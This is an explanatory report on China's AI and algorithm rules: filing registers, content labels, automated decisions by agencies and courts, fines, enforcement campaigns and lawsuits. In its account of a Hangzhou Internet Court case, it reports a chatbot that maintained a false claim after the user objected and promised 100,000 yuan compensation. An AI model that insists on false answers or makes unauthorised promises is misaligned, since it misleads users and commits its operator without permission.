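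The measures also contain two duties that benefit people outside government. Article 4 requires providers to take effective measures, suited to the type of service, to make it more transparent. This makes the Framework's recommendation binding but keeps its weakness, since it sets no minimum and doesn't specify who the information is for. Article 10 is more concrete and requires providers to publish who the service is for, when to use it and for what purposes. The CAC's notices add that an app already on the market should display the name and number of the filed or registered service it uses. A user of the travel agency's app can then find out which company's model the app uses.

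Since 1 September 2025, binding measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 have also required labels on AI-generated content. A visible or audible label is for the audience, while a hidden label in the file's metadata identifies the content as AI-generated and records the company that provided the service. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files and add a notice if they find a hidden label. If there is no label but a platform detects other signs of AI generation, it marks the content as suspected AI output. A provider can give a user a copy without the visible label on request, but it must make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling the content and keep a record for at least six months. Taking a screenshot removes the metadata, so an unlabelled picture may still be AI-generated. Labelling has helped to drive stricter enforcement of the AI rules this year,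 according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

### How many algorithms and services are on record

Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 companies and other entities in the algorithm register as of November 2025. Generative AI services made up 67.3% of the entries, and algorithms that provide generative AI as technical support for other businesses made up another 20%. The register began with recommendation algorithms, which are now a small minority.

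The CAC counts generative AI services separately. By the end of 2025, 748 had completed national filing and local offices had registered 435 apps or functions, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the number of filed services had grown by two-thirds to 1,245 and the number of registered apps or functions had more than doubled to 955, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

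The pace also rose during the year. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) gives 48 new filings and 46 new registrations for January and February, a period that includes the long New Year holiday. In September and October there were 133 new filings and 224 new registrations. The 133 filings included three services that run on phones and one human-like companion service.

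Adding the algorithm total to these figures could count some products twice, because a chatbot provider normally has to file its algorithm as well as put its model through the review. The totals may also include companies with a financial reason to file. Pi and colleagues note that Shenzhen has offered subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

### The comparison with Britain

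Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies use to publish information about their algorithms. The government launched it as a voluntary scheme in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments and certain other public bodies in February 2024. The requirement comes from government policy rather than statute.

Pi and colleagues compared the Chinese and British systems in a study presented in Montreal in June 2026. They read 17 official Chinese documents and nine British ones, including laws, templates and instructions for filling in the forms. They compared the systems' aims, legal basis, coverage, required information and rules for publication and updates. They also analysed the published entries to see who had registered what. They did not interview officials or companies, so the study shows how the governments designed the registers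 and what they published, but it reveals little about how officials use them.

| | China's algorithm filing | Britain's ATRS |
|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Companies whose online services could shape opinion or mobilise people | Central government departments and certain other public bodies |
| Entries in 2025 | 5,822 | About 80 |
| Form | Seven templates for different algorithms | One template for all tools |
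| Official review | Completeness check for ordinary algorithms; testing for large generative models | None |
| Consequence of not registering | The service may be unable to launch, and regulators can impose penalties | No formal consequence |
| What the public sees | Six basic facts | The full record, apart from exempt information |

The two registers cover almost entirely different organisations. China's filing system targets companies, including shopping apps, while the ATRS requires British public bodies to publish records of their tools, such as one that helps a ministry decide who gets a benefit. Neither register is likely to help the woman whose bank refused her a loan, because the Chinese bank's program probably can't shape opinion and a British bank isn't a public body.

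The public learns far more from a British record. Its first tier gives the tool's name, a short description, the reason for using it and a contact address. The second covers how staff use the tool, human review, how people can appeal, the alternatives the organisation considered, and the model's data, performance and risks. During the pilot, the government published only the first tier and planned to share the second on request. It now publishes both by default, and readers can filter the records by organisation, function, region and other features.

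A detailed register entry can still be incomplete or out of date. In 2022 two English police forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley, published an entry for a tool meant to help officers judge the risk of further domestic abuse. The entry lists 46 risk factors, which is more than any Chinese courier can learn about the program that assigns his work. The forces also promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use, but by 2025 they had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry. Pi and colleagues learned only from other sources that the project was on hold. A House of Lords committee had argued in 2022 that a register needs regular checks and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

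### Whether the regulator's copy is enough

Critics can fairly object that companies disclose most of the useful detail to the state rather than the public. The six public facts don't let users judge whether an algorithm treats them fairly, or let researchers compare companies' risk controls. The state also chose which algorithms to cover based on their influence on public opinion, so it may read the files mainly with censorship and social stability in mind. The lists of blocked keywords that generative AI providers submit certainly serve that purpose.

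Defenders can reply that most people would gain little from seeing a model's architecture, while a regulator has the staff to review it and the power to act. Under Article 28 of the algorithm provisions, officials can assess an algorithm's security, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. Companies must keep network records and give technical help. Officials must protect the trade secrets they learn, which should make companies more candid. Publishing some details would also do harm. For example, a list of blocked keywords would show people which words to avoid to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

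The defence depends on officials checking the files, and Pi and colleagues could not observe whether they do. For generative AI, the workload is manageable. If one review takes an official ten working days, the 133 services filed in September and October would need 1,330 days, or about 33 people working full-time for those two months. Reviewing all 5,822 entries in the algorithm register with the same care would take about 230 people a year. Officials who checked only for completeness would need much less time, but they would miss a company that fills in every box and understates its risks. The CAC can cancel a filing if it discovers that the company obtained it with false information.

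Even entries with little detail can be useful in large numbers. Pi and colleagues used them to show how quickly generative AI overtook recommendation algorithms, and found that 76% of registrants had filed only one algorithm. DeepSeek appeared in the register in June 2024, seven months before it became famous worldwide, so a reader of the register could have spotted it early. The data can also be misread. Pi and colleagues conclude that a small number of established firms lead the industry, but the five with the most entries, headed by Tencent with 33, account for only 105 of the 5,822, less than 2%. Entry counts also don't show which companies have the most users or the best models. The CAC has better information on users, because companies report their monthly users in the part of the file that it doesn't publish.

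Companies have good reason to keep technical details secret, but not to withhold the facts that affected people need, such as what kinds of data a program uses, whether a person reviews its decisions and how to complain. British government departments publish these facts without revealing their code, although, unlike companies, they have no competitors.

Companies would probably write more cautiously if they knew that customers and rivals would read their answers. The CAC could therefore keep the full self-assessment confidential, require a longer public summary, and compare the two before issuing a filing number. It already receives the proposed public text and the confidential report in the same submission, so the extra work would mostly be reading them side by side.

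## Automated decisions by government bodies and courts

People who distrust an automated decision by the traffic police or a court can't choose a different one, as they could with a lender. The binding limits on how public bodies use automated systems come mainly from the Administrative Penalty Law, which covers fines and similar punishments, and PIPL. For newer uses, such as chatbots at government offices and software that drafts judgments, public bodies work mostly under guidance and internal policy, which citizens can seldom enforce.

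### When a camera supplies the evidence

The Standing Committee adopted the current version of the Administrative Penalty Law on 22 January 2021, and it took effect on 15 July, according to *Newly Amended Administrative Penalty Law Enters into Force*, from the legal information site China Justice Observer. Article 41 covers electronic monitoring equipment, such as traffic cameras, that authorities use to record violations. China Justice Observer (2021) has translated the full text.

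Before an authority uses a camera, it must carry out a legal review and a technical review. The camera must meet the relevant standards, be reasonably placed and have clear markings, and the authority must publish its location. The authority must review what the camera records, and can't use a record as evidence if it is unreviewed, unclear, incomplete or inaccurate. It must then promptly tell the person what the violation was, and make it easy for them to look up the facts and object.

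Other articles require the authority to tell the person, before it decides on a penalty, what it plans to impose, on what facts, for what reasons and under which rule. It must accept objections that prove to be right, and may not increase a penalty because someone objected. If it skips the notice or refuses to listen, it may not impose the penalty unless the person has explicitly waived the right to respond.

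These requirements are binding and far more exact than PIPL's rules on automated decisions. But Article 41 covers only evidence collected by machines, not programs that choose which restaurants to inspect or suggest the size of a fine. It also requires "administrative organs" to review the records but doesn't specify that a person must do it, so a police force could try to use a second program to check the photographs from the first. That would be hard to defend under Article 42, which requires qualified officers, normally at least two, to carry out penalties.

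### The Foshan fork

The best-known dispute over such a camera came in April 2021, after the legislature had adopted the new law but before it took effect. On 18 March 2020, the traffic police in Foshan, Guangdong province, had switched on a camera at a fork in an expressway. A year later, drivers were complaining online that the road's design made violations almost unavoidable. Posts claimed that the camera had caught more than 620,000 drivers and that fines exceeded 120 million yuan.

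In a statement reproduced in Huanqiu's *佛山交警回应“高速路口62万人被罚”* (2021), the police said that the camera had recorded 184,373 violations by 1 April 2021 and that the figure of 624,149 people, which came from a commercial app, was wrong. Zheng (2021), in *Traffic police fix fork in Foshan freeway*, reports that the police also denied the claim about the fines.

Neither report gives an official total for the fines. The usual penalty for an illegal lane change was 200 yuan and three licence points, so 184,373 fines would have come to about 36.9 million yuan. The rumoured 120 million yuan is roughly the app's figure multiplied by 200. The number of drivers is also unknown, but it is lower than the number of violations if any driver was caught more than once.

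More than 19 million vehicles a year passed the fork in that direction, or about 52,000 a day. The camera recorded about 485 violations a day, roughly one for every 107 vehicles. A drone video posted online appeared to show 27 violations in three minutes. At that rate, drivers would have reached the camera's daily average in under an hour, so either the drone filmed at an unusually bad time or the camera missed many violations.

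The police had a reasonable defence. The road company had followed the national standard for signs and markings, and the police had registered the camera and announced it before switching it on. Accidents on the stretch fell from 85 to 39 in a year, and injuries fell from 13 to 3. The fall in accidents is too large to be due to chance alone, but the police compared the same stretch over time, during a pandemic that changed how people travelled, so the camera may not explain all of it.

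Drivers objected that there was no dashed line where they could change lanes from the left, and no sign telling them to do so in advance. The road company then painted a dashed line beside the solid one, added signs and lane markings from 3 km before the fork, and lifted a rule that had kept lorries in the right-hand lane until the last moment. The speed of these changes suggests that the drivers' objections had merit.

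Article 41 would probably not have prevented the problem. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each photograph could have checked a day's worth in about four hours, and would have found that nearly every one did show a car crossing a solid line. The fault was visible only in the total number of violations. The law's requirement of reasonable placement is relevant, but the authority reviews the placement before the camera has recorded anything. A duty to re-examine any site with far more violations than similar roads would have worked better.

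The central government has since taken some steps towards this. A late 2021 circular from China's State Council on applying the law banned targets for confiscations and regulated how authorities install and use monitoring equipment. Later State Council guidelines, summarised in Mondaq's *A Plausible Administrative Effort to Constrain the Discretionary Power*, require local governments to find and remove unlawful, unauthorised or unnecessary cameras and to report new ones every year. The guidelines also forbid them from installing cameras just to raise more in fines. Local governments must follow these instructions, but a driver contesting a fine would do better to rely on the law itself.

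### Objecting through an app

The right to object is useful only if the channel for objecting works. In a 2024 case before Guangzhou's city government, a driver said the police had texted him on 12 March about a road-marking violation four days earlier. He said he objected through the police app the next day, arguing that the photographs did not clearly show the place or his car and that no sign had warned of a camera.

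The app rejected his objection the same day. The stated reason was that his grounds did not meet the requirements or did not match the actual violation. He couldn't find out from the app which police unit was responsible, and the hotline never connected him to a person. He told the city government that he eventually confirmed the penalty in the app and paid it to get the written decision he wanted to challenge.

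This is his side of the dispute, and an officer may well have read his objection, but he had no way to tell. The reply covered two quite different failings, so it didn't make clear which of his three points was wrong, or why. If his account is right, the police came close to restricting the right to object "in a disguised form" (China Justice Observer's translation), which Article 41 prohibits.

The police could reply that the driver waived his right by confirming the penalty, but the law requires an explicit waiver, and a button that people have to press before they can appeal is poor evidence of one. Few drivers will take a day off work to fight a 200-yuan fine, so most will get no hearing outside the app.

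### PIPL's rules for state bodies

Articles 33 to 37 of PIPL set special, binding rules for state bodies. A state body may handle personal data only as far as its legal duties require, and must stay within its legal powers and procedures. It doesn't need consent for this, so a taxpayer can't stop the tax office from using her income records. It must tell people how it handles their data unless the law requires secrecy or makes notice unnecessary, or notice would obstruct its work. The same rules cover other organisations that manage public affairs under legal authority.

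None of these special rules mentions Article 24, and the rest of PIPL applies to anything they don't cover. The right to an explanation of an automated decision therefore applies to government bodies, at least on the text. The rule that lets a body withhold a notice that would obstruct its work is about advance notices, and an official who used it to refuse an explanation would be stretching it. By the time someone asks for an explanation, the body has already decided, so there is usually little left to obstruct. A tax office would still have a fair case for keeping secret the exact pattern its program uses to flag suspected fraud.

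People who have been fined rarely need Article 24, since the Administrative Penalty Law already entitles them to know the facts and reasons behind the fine. Article 24 matters more when an automated system rejects someone's application for a benefit or permit.

The right to refuse a solely automated decision is harder to apply. Since 2018 the city of Shenzhen has run an "instant approval" system that grants some applications, such as graduates' requests for local residence registration, within seconds and without an official. Applicants are unlikely to object to a fast approval, so an office can avoid most disputes by letting its program only approve applications and sending the rest to an official. PIPL does not require this arrangement, but it gives people most of the protection that the right to refuse is meant to provide, even if they do not know the right exists.

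Enforcement against state bodies is weaker than against companies, which risk heavy fines. Under Article 68, if a state body neglects its duties, its superiors or the data protection authorities order it to correct the failure and can discipline the officials responsible. As with a company, the person can sue if the body rejects a request outright.

### What the Framework advises government users

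TC260's voluntary guidance recommends more precautions for public bodies than either law requires, but the most specific advice is in the oldest version, the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). It has a section for users in key areas, which it defines as government departments, critical information infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety or health. Under the framework, these users should assess and grade the risks before they adopt AI, audit their systems regularly, keep them under human control and avoid relying completely on AI to make decisions. They should also record the cases in which staff reject the AI's decision, study why the two disagreed, and be able to return quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident.

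When TC260 rearranged its guidelines by stage for version 2.0, as SESEC describes, it dropped this separate section. The 2025 text added the principle of preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the text also advises using deepfake detectors when governments release information and when judicial bodies collect evidence. Version 3.0 keeps the principle and the arrangement by stage, so a ministry now has to gather the advice relevant to it from the parts on deploying, operating and using AI. To cite the advice on recording rejected decisions, an official would need to use version 1.0.

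That advice is worth keeping, but the record needs careful reading because it doesn't show how many mistakes officials missed. Suppose a model recommends that a city office refuse 200 applications for a housing subsidy, and officials overrule it in 10 of those cases. The record would look the same whether the model was wrong about 10 of the refusals (5%) and staff caught every mistake, wrong about 20 and they caught half, or wrong about 100 and they caught a tenth.

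To find out, the office could give 50 of the other 190 refusals to different officials to decide afresh, without seeing the model's advice. If they approved three, then about 11 of the 190 households were probably wrongly refused. A sample of 50 leaves a wide margin, from about 3 households to about 30, but the office would know that its staff are missing some wrongful refusals.

The office also has to be able to fall back on manual work in practice. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 applications take 333 hours, or more than eight working days for five officials who do nothing else. The fallback won't work if the office has moved those five people to other jobs or if nobody remembers the old procedure. Deciding in advance which applicants can't wait would help.

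### Large models in government offices

The main official text on generative AI inside government is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission jointly issued on 10 October 2025. The two agencies describe it as a "basic reference" for government departments. It counts as guidance because it carries no penalties and gives citizens no rights, but much of it uses the word "shall", and local officials are unlikely to ignore a document from two central agencies.

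The guidelines list 13 uses for large models, from answering questions and drafting documents to predicting floods. They give the models a "supportive" role without defining that role. In law enforcement, for example, a model may help officers record case data, find leads, write case reports, look up the legal basis and similar cases, and recommend how to handle the matter. The officer still decides, but by then the model may have selected the facts, found the relevant law and proposed the result, and psychologists have shown that people readily accept a machine's advice.

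Departments should warn users on the screen about a model's limitations and label its output. They should test a system before launch, keep logs and audit them regularly, and prepare for emergencies. For common tasks such as answering questions, they should adopt only models that have completed the CAC's filing process and been proven on the market. If a department offers a generative AI service to the public, it must also comply with the binding 2023 generative AI measures.

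Human review is less firmly established than AI's supportive role suggests. The guidelines list manual review, automatic screening and cross-checking by several models as measures that departments should adopt "reasonably" according to the task. A department could therefore check one model with another instead of having a person review its output. If two models each gave wrong answers 5% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if both had learned an eligibility rule that the city had since changed, they would give the same wrong answer whenever someone asked about it.

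The guidelines also encourage departments to explore AI agents. Filling in forms and sending reminders is compatible with a supportive role, but closing files is much less so.

Another suggested use is to match policies with the people who qualify for them, so that an office can offer a benefit before anyone applies. This could help many people who don't know what they are entitled to. It also creates automated decisions that PIPL handles badly, because a family that the model misses never receives a refusal, and so has nothing to appeal and no reason to ask for an explanation. Offices that use such matching should keep the ordinary application open and advertise it.

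Under the guidelines, counties and lower levels of government should in principle use the models of the government above them instead of building their own. A province can test one shared system more thoroughly than a hundred small ones, but an undetected mistake will then affect the whole province. Each province is also supposed to keep a single inventory of its government models, data and computing power. The inventory is meant as a management tool, and the guidelines don't call for provinces to publish it, whereas Britain publishes its register of public-sector algorithms online.

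### Judges and their software

The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion in December 2022 that sets rules for the use of AI in the courts. (Its 2026 opinion covers disputes about AI that come before judges.) The 2022 opinion is judicial policy, which lower courts are expected to follow, but it is neither a law nor a judicial interpretation. It doesn't provide for overturning a judgment because a court used AI improperly.

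Under the opinion, AI may not decide a case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output can serve only as a reference, and the judge remains responsible for the ruling. Users may decline help from AI or stop using it at any time. Courts should also make their systems explainable and testable by the responsible bodies. When they introduce a product, they should describe its functions, performance and limits in plain language.

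The opinion lets users decline a tool, so a litigant faced with a court's chatbot can ask for a clerk instead. It is much less clear that she can stop the judge from consulting software about her case, because the user of a tool for finding similar cases is the judge.

Judges may not feel entirely free to decline AI advice either. In the same opinion, the court supports software that warns when a ruling departs from those in similar cases. The *South China Morning Post* reported in July 2022, five months before the opinion, that a judge who rejected the smart court system's recommendation had to explain why in writing. This extra work makes the recommendation more than a reference, especially for a judge with many cases waiting.

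Suppose prison sentences for a certain kind of theft have averaged 24 months, and the software warns about any sentence more than a quarter above or below that. A judge proposes 15 months because the thief has repaid the victim. The lower limit is 18 months, so she gets a warning. She can justify her decision to her superiors or add three months. If most judges in her position add the three months, later judgments will contain less evidence that repayment earns a shorter sentence, and software trained on them will be more likely to get such cases wrong.

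There are also serious arguments for these warnings. Two thieves with the same record and the same facts should not get 12 and 36 months because they came before different judges, and a warning may be the first sign of carelessness or bribery. In a good system, the judge would give a short reason, and nothing further would happen unless an appeal court later found that reason inadequate.

There is still little research on how well the tools perform. In *Automating Fairness?* (2021), the legal scholars Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and their colleagues examined how Chinese courts came to adopt AI. They found that the courts' data were incomplete and many of the algorithms were untested, and they warned that the technology could weaken judges' authority and widen the gap between litigants who can use it well and those who can't. Their study predates both the opinion and current language models,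 so it is better evidence of how the courts bought software than of how accurate the software is today.

*How Do Judges Use Large Language Models?* (2024), by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li, describes a more recent system at a court in Shenzhen, which had begun to use a language model systematically to draft judicial opinions. The judge reaches a preliminary decision, and the model then writes reasons for it. This order respects the rule that the judge decides, but it removes a useful check. A judge who has to write out her own reasons sometimes discovers that they don't work and changes her mind. She will seldom discover this if a model can write a fluent argument for either side. Courts could restore some of the check by having the model also draft the best case for the losing party.

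### The red codes in Henan

Most of these rules are designed for cases where an automated system might cause harm and a person can prevent it. But in Henan province in 2022, officials caused harm themselves, and a health app made it look like the result of an automated calculation.

During the pandemic, residents carried a health code on their phones. The system normally used health and travel data to assign each person a green, yellow or red code. Someone with a red code couldn't take a train or enter most buildings, and might have to go into quarantine. In April 2022, several small rural banks in Henan stopped customers from withdrawing savings. In June, depositors who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found their codes had turned red.

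Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors published their findings on 22 June. Officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had scanned a location code in Zhengzhou and 871 were outside the city and had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone else sent them. Two officials in the city's pandemic control headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided on the red codes without authorisation. The city punished five people, and Feng lost his Party and government posts. All the announced penalties were disciplinary.

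PIPL's right to refuse a solely automated decision would not have helped the depositors, because people made this decision. A human review by the same headquarters would not have helped either, and an explanation would have helped only if it was honest. The officials most plainly broke the provision that allows state bodies to use data only as their legal duties require, since keeping angry customers away from a bank has nothing to do with controlling a disease.

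Better controls could have stopped the staff. The system could have required a medical reason and a named officer for every manual change, and sent the log to a body outside the headquarters. That body would have noticed within minutes that hundreds of people with red codes were not in the city, had no positive test and all banked with the same few lenders. Instead, the depositors had to find the pattern themselves by comparing their phones and posting the results online.

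## Enforcement, lawsuits and liability

The officials who misused the health codes in Henan faced Party discipline. A company that breaks the rules on automated decisions risks fines, orders to change its software and lawsuits, but few such cases are publicly known. Neither the CAC nor the courts publish a separate count of cases under Article 24 of PIPL. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* reports that courts concluded 908 cases on data ownership and transactions in 2025, up 25.6% in a year, but that figure doesn't show how many people challenged an automated decision about them.

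### Fines from 100,000 yuan to 5% of turnover

| Binding source | Breach | Maximum for the company | Maximum for the people responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL | Ordinary | 1 million yuan, if it refuses to correct the breach | 100,000 yuan |
| PIPL | Serious | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover; loss of its licence | 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts |
| Algorithm provisions | Failing to file, to publish an algorithm's main workings or to offer an off switch | 100,000 yuan, if it refuses to correct the breach or the breach is serious | None |
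| Algorithm provisions | Unreasonable price differences; mistreating workers through dispatch algorithms | No fine of their own; other laws apply | Depends on the other law |

A company with a turnover of 10 billion yuan could pay up to 500 million yuan for a serious breach of PIPL, but at most 100,000 yuan for hiding how its recommendation algorithm works. The difference comes mainly from the State Council's cap on fines in departmental rules, which doesn't apply to laws such as PIPL.

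The low cap on fines matters less when an act also breaks a higher law, because regulators apply that law's penalties first. If a shopping app uses browsing histories to overcharge people, for example, regulators can apply the penalties in the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL). But the duty to inform the public has one of the weakest penalties in the system, because a platform that discloses nothing useful about its ranking algorithm risks only the small fine if it hasn't misused personal data.

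Regulators sometimes impose fines near the maximum. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, just under 5% of its turnover, and two of its executives 1 million yuan each. Most of the findings concerned excessive data collection, such as face data and screenshots from passengers' phones. One finding was more relevant to automated decisions, because Didi had analysed where passengers meant to travel without clearly telling them. But the CAC did not punish Didi for an unfair or unexplained decision.

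### The campaign against platform algorithms

From November 2024 to 14 February 2025, the CAC, the MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator ran a campaign against common problems with platform algorithms. Platforms first checked themselves against a list from the agencies, and local officials then reviewed the results. The list was for enforcing existing rules and created no new law, but a platform that ignored it could expect an inspection.

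The agencies told platforms not to charge people different prices for the same product because of their age, job or spending. Platforms also had to explain who could get a coupon and how many were available. If a customer failed to get one, the app had to give the real reason instead of a message such as "you're too late".

Delivery companies had to publish how they estimated delivery times, calculated pay and planned routes, and give couriers a way to appeal. Platforms had to stop pushing very similar content and let users mark what didn't interest them, to deal with closed recommendation loops that show people more and more of the same thing.

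Some companies responded in public. Meituan, the largest food delivery platform, announced that it would phase out pay deductions for late deliveries and make couriers log off after 12 hours of work. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, opened a website in 2025 that explains its recommendation system. The system predicts how likely a user is to take actions such as finishing or liking a video, multiplies each probability by a value assigned to that action, and ranks videos by the total. If finishing is worth 2 points and liking 1, a video with a 60% chance of being finished and a 10% chance of being liked scores 1.3. This explanation is much better than a statement like "we use your interests to improve your experience", but users would need the real values and predictions to check why a particular video appeared.

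Evidence on results is limited. The agencies described changes that platforms had made but published no before-and-after measurements, so outsiders cannot tell whether couriers had more time or customers paid fairer prices.

A newspaper test 16 months later gives a rough idea of pricing. For *“手机越贵打车越贵”？* (2026), *Yangcheng Evening News* reporters used the same account on a new iPhone and an eight-year-old Android phone. On Didi, a 34.9 km trip cost about the same on both phones, but the iPhone's first screen highlighted a premium car for 101.5 yuan, which appeared on the Android phone only at the top of the fourth screen. On the travel site Qunar, the same flight cost 1,039 yuan on the iPhone and 1,030 yuan on the Android phone because the Android phone got a bigger discount.

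The newspaper concluded that subtler differences in coupons and ranking were replacing crude price differences. That may be true, but the reporters had freshly installed the apps on the Android phone and only updated them on the iPhone, which might explain why Qunar offered a "new customer" benefit to an old account. A fair test would need fresh installs on both phones and many repeated comparisons. The reporters also had no similar test from before the campaign, so they couldn't show that the campaign caused any change.

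### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The clearest enforcement figures concern content. In April 2025 the CAC began a separate campaign against AI misuse, targeting face-swapping tools, missing labels, rumours and unfiled services. By June it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed more than 960,000 items and dealt with about 3,700 accounts. These figures show that the CAC can act quickly on a large scale, but they provide almost no evidence about whether companies explain their decisions.

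On 25 July 2026 the market regulator imposed an antitrust penalty of 5.179 billion yuan on Ctrip, China's biggest online travel company, made up of a 3.521 billion yuan fine and 1.658 billion yuan in confiscated illegal gains. It was the largest recent penalty on a company that customers accuse of algorithmic price discrimination, but it was not for that practice. 听风译码 (2026) complains in *携程认了51亿罚单，但杀熟的算法还在替你定价* that the pricing algorithms are still running. Ctrip announced 19 corrective measures, but addressed price discrimination only with a phrase about "algorithms for good". Shanghai's consumer council wanted the company to rebuild its pricing algorithm and make its prices transparent.

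The complaint about transparency is fair, but the evidence of price discrimination is weaker than it looks. 听风译码 describes a traveller who saw a room in Japan for 7,000 yuan on Ctrip and paid 4,000 at the front desk, but Ctrip might have shown everyone the same high price. To prove discrimination, the traveller would need to know what other customers saw at the same moment, and Ctrip holds those records. The same commentary cites Fudan University research in which more than 60% of travel platform users suspected they had been victims. Such widespread suspicion is a problem for the industry, but it doesn't measure how often price discrimination occurs.

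Provinces have begun to add their own rules, which bind companies only within the province's authority. In Guangdong, online sellers may not secretly charge people different prices for the same product on the same terms based on data about their habits or willingness to pay. 吴 (2026), in *广东：“大数据杀熟”可处违法所得10倍罚款*, reports fines of one to ten times the illegal gains, in force since 1 October 2026. If there are no gains, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan. A seller that overcharged 10,000 customers by 60 yuan each would gain 600,000 yuan and could be fined up to 6 million yuan, in addition to losing the gains.

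These fines apply only where no other law or regulation sets the penalty, according to *Southern Metropolis Daily*'s *广东出台新规，向“大数据杀熟”与“霸王条款”说“不”* (2026). The words "without their knowledge" are also open to dispute, because a seller might mention personalised prices deep in its terms of service and insist that every customer knew. Shandong followed on 1 December with a data regulation that bans unreasonable differences in treatment and requires platforms to keep automated decisions transparent and fair, according to IT Home's *《山东省数据条例》明起施行* (2026).

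In *中消协观点：网购“AB货”同价不同质 公平交易不容“欺生凌弱”* (2026), the China Consumers Association (中国消费者协会) describes sellers who charge everyone the same price but send worse goods to remote villages, where returning a parcel is difficult. The association argues that using profiles to choose who gets the worse goods breaches Article 24 of PIPL and the ban on price discrimination in the algorithm provisions. Both texts cover trading conditions as well as prices, so the argument is sound. But the association is not a regulator or a court, and its statement carries no penalty.

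### A hotel room, a hidden post and a chatbot's promise

The best-known lawsuit over algorithmic pricing also involved Ctrip. In July 2020 a woman surnamed Hu, who belonged to a membership tier that promised discounts, paid 2,889 yuan through the app for a hotel room. When she arrived, she learned that the hotel itself charged 1,377.63 yuan. Ctrip refunded 1,268 yuan of the difference and argued that it was only a platform and that another company had sold the room.

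In July 2021 a district court in Shaoxing, Zhejiang province, found that Ctrip had deceived a customer. The court reasoned that Ctrip, as an intermediary, had to report the price truthfully, but had promised her a discount without checking what its suppliers charged. Chinese consumer law allows triple damages for fraud, so the court awarded her three times the price difference of 1,511.37 yuan, plus the 243.37 yuan that Ctrip had not yet refunded, for a total of 4,777.48 yuan.

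Hu could win by showing that the price was false and the promised discount missing, without proving that a program had raised the price because of her past bookings. PIPL was not yet in force. Newspapers nevertheless presented the judgment as a victory over algorithms that exploit loyal customers. The case is useful to customers who can compare a price with a promise, but less so to someone who suspects discrimination and has only her own receipt as evidence.

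A more recent case before the Beijing Internet Court centered on an automated decision. A user posted a short answer on a content platform. The platform's software flagged it as unlabeled AI-generated text, and the platform hid the post and barred him from posting for a day. He appealed through the platform, lost, and sued for breach of contract.

The platform argued that the post lacked human feeling. The court found that the platform had neither provided adequate evidence nor reasonably explained how it reached its conclusion. The court also refused to make the user prove that he had written the post himself, because people don't keep drafts of a few sentences typed on the spot. The platform had to restore the post and delete the violation from its records.

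In the strongest known example of a Chinese company losing a case because it could not justify an algorithm's result, the court asked for a reasonable degree of explanation but did not demand the source code. However, the case rested on the user's contract, and Chinese courts are not formally bound by one another's judgments. A bank's customer could cite the reasoning, but another judge could decline to follow it.

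The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in a case about a chatbot. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked the chatbot about a university and received false information about one of its campuses. When he objected, the chatbot still replied that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. It later acknowledged the mistake and suggested that he sue, and Liang sued for 9,999 yuan.

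The court held that an AI system is not a legal person, so it can't itself make a promise, and that the company had not made this promise through it. The court also found that the company was not at fault, because it had warned users that answers could be wrong and had used common methods to make them more reliable. Liang had not shown any actual loss. A company can avoid liability without preventing every false answer, since preventing them all would be impossible with present models.

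### The Supreme People's Court's opinion on AI disputes

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion to guide judges in disputes involving AI. Its 24 articles cover topics from deepfakes to self-driving cars, and the court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026) gives the full text of the early ones. The opinion is judicial policy and creates no new law, like the court's 2022 opinion on its own use of AI, but Zhao notes that the new opinion carries significant authority in practice.

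Under Article 3, a person who claims that AI has harmed them must prove that the defendant was at fault, unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider how and where people use the system, how autonomous it is, how transparent the technology and information are, the risks, and what the company did, and could technically have done, to prevent harm. When judging a user of AI, they should consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

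Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University supports fault-based liability in China Daily's *Legal guidelines 'seat belt' for artificial intelligence use* (2026), arguing that liability without fault could discourage innovation. The court gives the same reason in *People's Daily*'s report *平衡保护个人信息权益与人工智能产业发展* (2026). This approach burdens injured people, who must find out what a company did wrong inside a system they can't see.

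Many people affected by automated decisions are in a better position than this. Article 69 of PIPL, which is binding, presumes fault when a company's handling of personal data harms someone. Article 3 of the opinion leaves such rules in place. Suppose a lender's program attributes a man's late payments to a woman with the same name, and she has to borrow elsewhere at an extra cost of 2,000 yuan. She must prove the mistake and her loss, but the lender must then prove that it wasn't at fault. If a chatbot merely gives her bad advice about loans, she would normally have to prove that the company was at fault.

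Article 7 adds a notice rule for defamatory or private material that a generative AI service produces. The injured person sends the provider initial evidence and proof of identity, and the provider becomes liable if it doesn't promptly take steps such as stopping the output. Si Yanli, a deputy head of the court's research office, defends the rule in Yicai Global's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026). She argues that providers can't predict what users will type or review every answer, but can act once someone tells them about a problem.

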